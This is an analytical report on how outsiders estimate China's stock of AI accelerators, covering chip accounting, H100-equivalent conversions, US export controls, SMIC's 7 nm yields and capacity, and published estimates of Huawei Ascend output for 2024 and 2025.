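# Estimating how many AI chips a rival state holds: the case of China

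## What is being counted, and in what units

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for the calculations that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the leading ones. The best-known Chinese line is Ascend, from the telecommunications company Huawei. The number of AI chips a country's companies can use largely determines how large a model they can train and how many people they can serve with it, so outsiders have tried for several years to work out how many China has. The Chinese government publishes totals for national computing power, but in units that are hard to convert into numbers of chips, and most chip companies report only revenue, from which analysts have to infer how many chips they sold.

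What an estimate should count depends on its purpose. US officials have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and to know whether the restrictions reduce what arrives, they need a figure for each year and route. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argues that without a credible count Washington can only guess how well its controls work. Researchers who compare national AI capacity care less about how chips arrived and more about everything Chinese developers can run their models on, including machines abroad. If states ever agreed to limit their computing, inspectors would need an independent estimate of the hardware inside a country to check its declaration.

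### The accounting

The sum behind almost every estimate is simple:

stock in the country = legal imports + domestic output + smuggled chips − retired chips

A stock is what the country holds on a given date, and a flow is what it adds in a period, usually a year. Each term on the right is a flow added up over all the years since the count began. Stocks and flows are easy to confuse, and doing so causes large errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in the methodology for its chip sales data that Huawei produced about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The flow for 2025 is about 800,000, and the two years together add about 1.25 million to the stock.

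Most estimates leave out retirements. ChinaTalk adds up chips sold without subtracting those that have burned out. Epoch AI does not model retirements either, though it assumes a chip typically lasts three to six years. The omission makes little difference for now, because the oldest chips in ChinaTalk's count, Nvidia A100s that Chinese customers bought between 2020 and 2022, make up only about 3% of the computing capacity it places inside China. The error will grow as the much larger purchases of later years age.

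"Domestic output" normally means finished chips from Chinese designers, wherever the parts were made. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processing silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Adding those imported parts to a count that already includes the finished 910C would count them twice. Production also differs from sales. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Even after a chip is sold, it may wait months for a data centre to house it.

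The identity leaves out chips that Chinese companies use remotely. A Chinese company can, for example, rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them over the internet. Those chips add to what Chinese developers can do, so anyone comparing AI capacity will want to include them. But they are outside China, another government can cut off access, and the same data centre may also serve American customers, so they don't belong in China's total in the way that a chip in Shenzhen does. ChinaTalk adds them as a separate item, and at about a million H100s' worth they are the largest part of its total. Some chips may also be counted twice. If a dealer lawfully ships chips to a Malaysian data centre and then moves them to China, they belong under smuggling, but an estimator who works from the data centre's original order will also count them as remote access.

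### From a wafer to a finished chip

People use the word "chip" for several objects. In this report, one chip means one package, the complete assembly of logic dies, memory and the base they share. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies. Factories state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. The die that does the arithmetic is the logic die. It cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers of powerful chips put two or more side by side. Next to them sit stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which exchange data with the logic dies over thousands of very short wires. The base under the logic dies and memory is usually another piece of silicon that carries the wiring.

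Each chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips) outside China. Epoch AI concluded from the small print on his slide that he was counting each die as a GPU, so the figure meant 3 million chips.

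Not every die works. The share that does is the yield, and it depends heavily on size. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one, and yield drops exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density gives a yield of only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's logic dies would work, at roughly 665 square millimetres each, and about 35% of the dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, at roughly 400 square millimetres each. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of Huawei's yields, and many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose process is more mature than anything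 in China. Still, they show why Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies as it came to depend on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer.

Assembly also has a yield, which Epoch AI sets at 80% for Huawei's packages. An estimator who starts from wafers therefore multiplies their number by the dies per wafer and the die yield, divides by the dies per package, and multiplies by the assembly yield. An error at any step carries through in full to the chip count. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so wafers started in the autumn count toward the next year's flow of chips.

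With this many uncertain inputs, estimators usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give every input a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly draws one value at random from each range and calculates the result. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 draws for its estimate of smuggling. The middle result is the median, and the range that covers the central 90% of results is the 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI combines uncertain unit counts with uncertain performance ratings and gets 180,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's output in 2024, with an interval from 130,000 to 240,000.

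An interval like that reflects only the uncertainties the estimator thought to include. ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose by 30% after news broke of a single alleged scheme involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, because its author then raised the lower end of one range.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them means little. The usual remedy is to express each one as a fraction or multiple of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The calculation is:

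H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × rated speed ÷ 1,979

The rated speed is the chip's peak rate for dense arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. For the H100, it is 1,979. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication; manufacturers sometimes advertise higher rates that assume it can skip multiplications by zero. The number format has to be fixed because chips run faster on shorter numbers. At 16 bits, the H100's rate is only 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used the same 8-bit measure and put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e, which Epoch AI has since raised to about 20 million.

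Take the H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 of them. (The seven digits come out of a model. Nobody has tallied the chips, and the last four or five digits mean nothing.) The H20's rated speed is 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 of an H100:

1,495,352 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 224,000 H100e

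The rating can be checked using total processing performance (TPP), the measure US export rules apply to chips. TPP is the rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A report from the brokerage Bernstein lists the H20's TPP as 2,368, and dividing that by 8 bits gives 296 trillion operations per second.

The 910C takes one more step, because Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for it. Epoch AI assumes that the chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. ChinaTalk's total for 650,000 of these chips implies about 1,519:

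650,000 × 1,519 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 499,000 H100e

In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI avoids the assumption by dividing the chip's 16-bit rating by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second. With the commonly quoted ratings of 780 to 800 trillion, the same 650,000 chips equal 513,000 to 526,000 H100e. The two methods differ by about 5% at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips Huawei made.

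The two examples also show why a common unit is useful. China has more than twice as many H20s as 910Cs, but the 910Cs have more than twice the combined rated speed.

Other Chinese chips are harder to convert into H100e. Published ratings for the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, depending on the version, so 600,000 of them could equal 170,000 to 243,000 H100e. For Cambricon's main product, the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI lists three conflicting figures from public reports, equivalent to 0.26, 0.28 and 0.35 of an H100. Epoch AI uses 0.26 and says the evidence is weak.

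### What the unit leaves out

A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrive as fast as the processor can use them. Data often arrive more slowly than that, depending on the job. Running a finished model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves. Then, in decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the model's stored parameters from memory. Decode therefore depends much more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data pass between the memory and the logic die, than on arithmetic.

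Nvidia gave the H20 about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but unusually high memory bandwidth for a chip of its class. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 at serving models, even though the conversion above counts it as 0.15 of one. If so, China's 1.5 million H20s would be equivalent to at least 1.5 million H100s for inference, nearly seven times the total that the conversion gives. This is the extreme case, since prefill still needs arithmetic. The low score is much fairer for training, so a single total in H100e cannot be right for both uses.

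Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share one compute die, so they get the same score, but one has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the other has 4. Epoch AI has also tried converting by bandwidth instead of arithmetic. It projects that in 2028, if Huawei is limited to Chinese-made HBM, the company's output will be around 1 million H100e by arithmetic and 2.8 million by bandwidth, or about 1% and 3.2% of Nvidia's.

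Software also limits what Huawei's chips can do. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a mature set of tools called CUDA. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is years behind, and Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to deliver less in practice than their ratings imply. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It is hard to say how large a discount to apply for software, which can make a very large difference even on identical hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip on one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk applies a discount, which seems reasonable given how little evidence there is for any particular figure, but it makes their Huawei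 totals upper limits on what the chips can do.

The conversion also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one model. Nvidia's H800, another version for China, had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but a slower network connection, and ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one H100.

The H20 is scored too low and the Ascends too high, but there is no particular reason for these errors to cancel out. They affect different chips doing different work, and the mix of chips in China changes every year.

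### The US controls that shaped the flows

The odd mixture of chips in China is mostly a result of American rules. Washington set its early limits by arithmetic speed and network speed, and Nvidia kept redesigning its products to stay just inside them, giving up what the rules measured and keeping what they did not. A unit based only on arithmetic is therefore least reliable for the chips that Nvidia designed to get around a limit on arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. The main steps were these:

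- 7 October 2022: BIS announced limits on China's ability to buy and to make certain high-end chips, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The A100 fell under them. Nvidia replaced it in China with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed and had slower networking.
- 17 October 2023: BIS released two further rules to reinforce the first set, and these caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it began shipping in February 2024.
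- 2 December 2024: BIS brought HBM itself under control. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs gives 2 December as the effective date, with compliance on some items delayed until 31 December. Chinese companies had already built up large stocks of foreign memory.
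- April 2025: the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China, according to Epoch AI, and blocked the MI308X, the equivalent chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, in the same month.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opened the way to conditional sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory. President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as the legal publisher JD Supra reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse such licences; it now considers them case by case, for chips with a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100s. BIS also requires independent testing of the chips in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese purchaser.
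- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect, four days after BIS (2026) announced it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China (Hong Kong included) or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equal to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for such chips to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, so estimates of remote access from before the rule may describe capacity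 that Chinese customers are about to lose.

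## SMIC's 7-nanometre chip of 2023 and the estimation of factory output

The October 2022 rules also covered the machines that make chips, since a ban on Nvidia's products would achieve little if Chinese factories could soon produce substitutes. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any particular part of a chip, but a smaller one means that more transistors fit into the same area. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in autumn 2023, the Biden administration meant to push Chinese manufacturing back to processes older than 14 nm by cutting factories off from new machines, spare parts and outside advice. ChinaTalk adds that officials stopped at 14 nm partly because they doubted that the Dutch, the Germans and the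 Japanese would accept tighter limits.

SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Many people in Washington were surprised, although specialists had known for a year that SMIC could make such chips.

### Whether SMIC could make the chip

SMIC lacked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light, and EUV light can print very fine lines in one exposure. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also reach 7 nm if the factory builds up a layer's pattern in several steps. This method, called multiple patterning, takes more machine time, costs more and creates more chances for defects. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018.

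In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and measures their structures, found 7 nm features in the MinerVa, a bitcoin-mining processor made by SMIC. The chip was easy to make, because it measured only 4.6 by 4.2 millimetres (Tom's Hardware, *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*) and needed none of the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor has. Some engineers doubted that SMIC's process should be called 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that one of the process's three key spacings was larger than in TSMC's 10 nm process and the other two were the same.

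Before August 2023, specialists expected SMIC to make only a small number of simple 7 nm chips. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Abt answered questions about the mining chip for TechInsights and expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited" because 7 nm chips are hard to make without EUV. A commentary in eeNews Europe argued that an embargo on EUV machines alone would make 7 nm chips more expensive for SMIC but would not prevent it from making them.

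Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights bought one and took it apart. The main processor, the Kirin 9000s, measured 107 square millimetres, more than five times the area of the mining chip. Its gates, fins (the raised strips of silicon that form the transistors) and lowest wiring layers were more closely spaced than in SMIC's 14 nm process but less closely than in 5 nm processes, so the analysts classed it as 7 nm. Markings on the die pointed to SMIC and its second 7 nm process, N+2. The mining chip had used the first, N+1. Unlike the mining chip, the Kirin 9000s had everything a modern phone processor needs, including dense memory and a 5G modem.

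The teardown showed that SMIC could make a complex 7 nm chip, but gave very little information about how many it was making. Teardowns reveal the structures, materials and dimensions of purchased chips. As Abt had explained a year earlier, they cannot identify the machines that made the chips. They also cannot show how many dies failed, because those never leave the factory.

### What "at scale" could mean

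At a House committee hearing on 19 September 2023, Representative Darrell Issa told Raimondo that the phone proved China had "seven nanometer capability". She replied that the news had upset her, and that the only good part was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. Both could be right, since Issa was talking about whether China could make such chips and Raimondo about whether it could make them in large numbers, but the public argument over whether export controls had failed kept confusing the two questions. Van Gerven was one of the few to separate them. He wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that nobody should have been surprised that SMIC could make the chip, since DUV machines can do it.

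Officials' emphasis shifted over the following months. Two weeks after the House hearing, Raimondo told the Senate that the phone was "incredibly disturbing" and asked for different tools to enforce the controls, according to Lim (2023), *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, told a House panel that the chip's performance and yields might both be too low for the phone's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. By April 2024 Raimondo was arguing that the chip was years behind American ones, which showed that the controls were working, according to Manners (2024), *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*.

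None of them said what number would count as "scale". The CSIS paper allows a rough check. One of its industry sources put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes, 14 nm and 7 nm together, at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of that on 7 nm. CSIS assumed 550 Huawei processors per wafer, and its sources put the yield at roughly 50%:

11,700 wafers × 12 months × 550 dies × 50% ≈ 39 million phone processors a year

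Huawei expected about 20 million of its 2023 phones to use the new chip and planned to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with such chips. Those are large volumes for the phone business. If the CSIS figures were about right, SMIC could meet the 2023 demand but would have to expand or improve its yield to meet demand in 2024. Raimondo's statement was still defensible in September, three weeks after the launch, because she claimed only a lack of evidence. But the number that mattered for American policy was how many AI chips the same factory could make, and a phone processor is a poor guide to that.

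### From a phone die to an AI die

The reason is the yield formula from the previous section, Y = exp(−A × D). Turned round, it gives the defect density behind Epoch AI's example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres (1.37 square centimetres) with a yield of 70%:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre

This is the density that left a yield of 12% at 800 square millimetres and 18% for the 910C's logic dies.

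A larger die also means fewer dies on a wafer. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. That is the area of 106 dies of 665 square millimetres, but only about 80 fit because rectangles don't fill a circle. Suppose a factory uses 10,000 wafers a month for the 910C. The two columns below differ only in yield.

| Each month | Yield 18% | Yield 36% |
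|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies printed (80 per wafer) | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Dies that work | 144,000 | 288,000 |
| Packages (two dies each) | 72,000 | 144,000 |
| Finished chips (80% survive assembly) | 57,600 | 115,200 |
| Finished chips in a year | about 690,000 | about 1,380,000 |

Raising the AI chip's yield to 36% would double the number of finished chips with no new factory or machine. That yield requires a defect density of about 0.15, at which the phone processor's yield would be 81% instead of 70%. An outsider would have great trouble detecting this improvement of 11 percentage points.

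The formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than it predicts, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a weaker model. But a die without fatal defects can still run too slowly or draw too much power. Engineers call the share that meets the speed and power requirements the parametric yield, and outsiders know even less about it.

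### Published estimates of SMIC's yield

The public estimates for SMIC's 7 nm processes differ greatly once they are put on a common basis. The last column of the table uses the formula to convert each estimate into the yield it would imply for a 910C die. For the 2023 estimates, the calculation starts from the Kirin 9000s die, which has an area of 107 square millimetres.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Implied yield at 665 mm² |
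|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Unnamed commentators | 10% | practically zero |
| September 2023 | Patel and colleagues | 0.14 defects per cm² | 39% |
| Autumn 2023 | CSIS, from industry sources | roughly 50% | about 1% |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | "poor" | – |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, as an illustration | 70% at 137 mm² | 18% |

The estimate of 0.14 comes from Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They heard it from sources in China and called it hearsay. They had two other reasons to think the yield was good, though they did not regard these as proof. TechInsights' pictures showed clean, even structures, and users on Chinese forums reported little difference in performance between Mate 60 Pro phones. When yield is poor, the seller often loosens the tests to save more chips, and buyers then notice that performance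 varies. The article dismissed the 10% figure as nonsense.

According to CSIS, TSMC reached a 76% yield in 2017 on its first 7 nm process, before it brought in EUV, so 50% is believable for SMIC's phone chip. It is less believable if it counts only failures from defects, because the formula would then imply that only about one 910C die in 75 worked, and SMIC could hardly have made Ascend dies in quantity. Either the failures also included chips that were too slow or used too much power, or the process improved a good deal after 2023, and probably both are true.

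Two projections of AI chip output from that autumn allowed for the larger dies, but probably not by enough. CSIS warned that AI chips lose more to defects because they are far larger than phone processors, yet it thought 35,000 wafers a month could produce perhaps 10 million of them a year "even at low yields". With 910C-sized dies this would take a yield of about 30%. The defect density implied by the 50% yield that CSIS reports for phone chips would give only around 450,000 working dies a year. Patel and colleagues wrote that 30,000 wafers a month could support over 10 million dies of the H100's size at a yield of 50%. Their own defect density implies a yield of 86% for the phone processor, but only 33% for a die of about 800 square millimetres. A 50% yield at that size would need about 0.09 defects per square centimetre, close to the density they attributed to TSMC. Their argument did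 not depend on exactly 10 million, and a few million would still have worried Washington, but both projections were too high on the evidence in the same texts.

Two years later the same firm was more pessimistic about yields. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe them as poor and blame an immature process, the export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as Ascend's. They still expect yields to improve and call their own assumptions conservative. Some of the change is due to the product, since the 2023 article assessed a phone processor.

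### How outsiders estimate capacity

SMIC used to publish some capacity figures. CSIS traces the growth of SN1, SMIC's 14 nm factory in Shanghai, from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to a claimed 15,000 at the end of 2020, with a target of 35,000. CSIS found no public data on capacity growth at SN2, the neighbouring factory where SMIC makes its 7 nm chips, so analysts have had to estimate it from the chipmaking machines.

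The 2023 SemiAnalysis article estimated the output of SMIC's first 7 nm factory from its lithography machines. Sources told SemiAnalysis that the factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines from ASML by mid-2024. A wafer passes through such a machine once for each layer the machine prints. ASML advertises 330 passes an hour for its newest model, but SemiAnalysis assumed half that, 165. It also assumed 60 passes per wafer, although it thought only about 40 layers needed these machines.

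15 machines × 165 passes an hour ÷ 60 passes per wafer ≈ 41 wafers an hour

41.25 wafers × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ 29,700 wafers a month

Rounded up, this gives their estimate of 30,000. The calculation assumes that every machine runs day and night without stopping, which no factory manages, but its cautious assumptions about speed and layers allow for that. Rumours from China put the same factory's output at 50,000. To reach that, SMIC would need to cut the passes to 50 per wafer and process about 230 wafers an hour, still well below ASML's advertised speed.

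The weak point of this method is that it is hard to tell which chips the machines make. The same DUV tools make 28 nm chips for cars and appliances, and CSIS's sources said that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment when it moves between 14 nm and more advanced processes. A count of machines therefore gives only an upper limit on advanced-chip output, and the actual figure depends on how SMIC uses them. Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of buying tools "for 28 nm" and installing them on 7 nm lines. One industry source told CSIS that diversion of materials and spare parts was rampant, while others said that rumours of whole machines being diverted were entirely false. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, but these customs totals cannot settle the question because they cover every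 kind of factory and leave out components and spare parts.

The published capacity figures are closer together than the yields, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Date | Source | Wafers a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Patel and colleagues | 30,000 some quarters after mid-2024 | 7 nm, first factory |
| Autumn 2023 | CSIS | 35,000, rising to 50,000 by the end of 2024 | 14 nm and 7 nm together |
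| June 2025 | Jefferies | nearly 50,000 in 2025 | "advanced node" |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | 7 nm and below |

The figure from the investment bank Jefferies appeared in The National (2025). The SemiAnalysis estimates are the firm's conservative case for SMIC alone. The agreement between the estimates is somewhat reassuring, but the analysts probably talk to many of the same suppliers and track the same machine deliveries, so an error in those sources would affect all the estimates. CSIS's figure of 50,000 for the end of 2024 looks optimistic beside the later figures if SMIC moved most of its machines to 7 nm, and about right if it did not.

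### Capacity is not output

A factory's capacity is the number of wafers it can start, but what it makes with them is a business decision. This explains an apparent conflict in the 2025 figures. The National contrasted Jefferies' figure of 50,000 wafers a month with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the US undersecretary of commerce for industry and security, who put Huawei's Ascend capacity for the year at no more than 200,000 chips. Both can be true, because at a yield of 18%, making 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 2,900 wafers a month, or 6% of the capacity Jefferies described. How much of its capacity SMIC gave to Ascend, and with what yield, remains in dispute.

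Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share, since small phone processors yield better and are better business. They rejected Kessler's figure because SMIC could raise the share quickly. But they overstated the result, writing that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies per month. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. At an 18% yield, they would give about 290,000 working dies a month, or 3.5 million a year, so Patel and colleagues presumably meant "millions per year".

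Estimating SMIC's output from Huawei's sales can also mislead. In autumn 2024 SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei relied mainly on SMIC for its AI chips, that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main die, and that the supply made outside China was relatively small. By September 2025 the firm had reversed this view. It counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had obtained in violation of export controls, and said they had sustained Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. An estimate of SMIC's yield based on the number of Ascend chips in that period would therefore have counted TSMC's dies as SMIC's. By that September SemiAnalysis also believed that memory would soon replace logic dies as the limit on Ascend production.

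### The N+3 process

In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a newer process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. The previous year's flagship had still used N+2. The 2023 SemiAnalysis article had predicted that Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived in that period but is not a true 5 nm process. TechInsights classed it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that TechInsights' measurements showed it well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

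SemiAnalysis has since opened the same chip in its own laboratory. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. Judging by the two dimensions they report, logic cells take up about 18% less area than on N+2. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+3 for the compute dies of the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960.

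N+3 is a denser process than N+2, so it puts more computing into each die, but it also takes more steps. SMIC reached that density by making its finest wiring layer with two successive rounds of pattern-splitting, called quadruple patterning. If the average wafer needed 70 passes through the DUV machines instead of 60, for example, the 15 machines in the earlier calculation would turn out about 25,500 wafers a month instead of 29,700. Each added step can also introduce defects. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges", especially in the finest wiring. If he is right, applying N+2's wafer counts and yields to the Ascend 950 will overstate its output, although the 950's smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres will make up for some of this.

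Counting only SMIC's own factories may also come to understate China's output. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Huawei is also building factories, and Patel and colleagues cited reports in 2025 suggesting that their combined output could exceed SMIC's within a year. Patel and colleagues' projection of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026 includes none of that output.

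## How many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to a little over 800,000, and people on both sides of the American debate over export controls have relied on one end or the other.

The lowest figure comes from the US government. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, Kessler, who heads BIS, said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He was speaking on 12 June 2025 at the House of Representatives hearing *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

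Others expected far more. A month earlier, Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh had forecast shipments of 700,000, counting the 910A, 910B and 910C together, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September 2025 Patel and colleagues put the year's total at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, and the total for 2024 at 507,000, mostly 910Bs. That month Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This implies about 300,000 for 2025. Gulf News also ran the story, as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

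Epoch AI weighed the other published estimates and arrived at totals of about 450,000 chips for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025. Reuters saw figures from the market research firm IDC after 2025 had ended, and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives Huawei's share as about 812,000 chips.

| Year | Source | Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
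| 2024 | 36Kr, in Epoch AI | about 400,000 | 910B | press report |
| 2024 | Financial Times, in Epoch AI | 200,000 | 910B | press report |
| 2024 | Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 450,000 | 910B | brokerage estimate |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | all Ascends | the firm's supply-chain data |
| 2024 | Epoch AI, 2026 | about 450,000 | all Ascends | weighing of the estimates above |
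| 2025 | Mizuho, in TechNode, May 2025 | 700,000 | all 910 models | brokerage forecast |
| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | Ascend production capacity | government assessment |
| 2025 | Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 700,000 | 350,000 each of 910B and 910C | brokerage estimate |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News, September 2025 | about 300,000 | 910C only | people familiar with Huawei's plans |
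| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | all Ascends | the firm's supply-chain data |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | about 800,000 | all Ascends | mainly the SemiAnalysis estimate |
| 2025 | IDC, in The Decoder | about 812,000 | cards shipped | market research |

Several of these figures are compatible once they are converted to the same unit. The remaining disagreements are over how many of the chips were 910Cs and what Kessler meant by 200,000.

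### Dies, packages and models

The 910B has one logic die, and the 910C has two of the same kind in one package, so a given stock of dies makes half as many 910Cs as 910Bs. Huawei's overall plans were for up to 1 million dies in 2025 and as many as 1.6 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources. Counting these dies as finished chips would considerably overstate Huawei's output. The 2026 plan, for example, consists of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies, which together use 1.6 million dies.

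The same arithmetic for 2025 goes a long way towards reconciling Bloomberg with the brokerages:

300,000 910Cs × 2 dies = 600,000 dies

1,000,000 − 600,000 = 400,000 dies left, enough for 400,000 910Bs

That makes 700,000 chips, the same total as Mizuho's and Bernstein's. It is an upper limit, because the sources said "up to" 1 million dies and included dies that Huawei already had in its inventory. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 doesn't contradict the brokerages' 700,000, because it covers a single model and theirs covers all of them.

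For each estimate that gives a split between models, the next table shows the equivalent number of dies and H100e. It uses the conversion rates behind ChinaTalk's totals, about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Chips | Dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 | about 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 | about 530,000 |
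| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 | about 385,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1,000,000 | up to about 365,000 |

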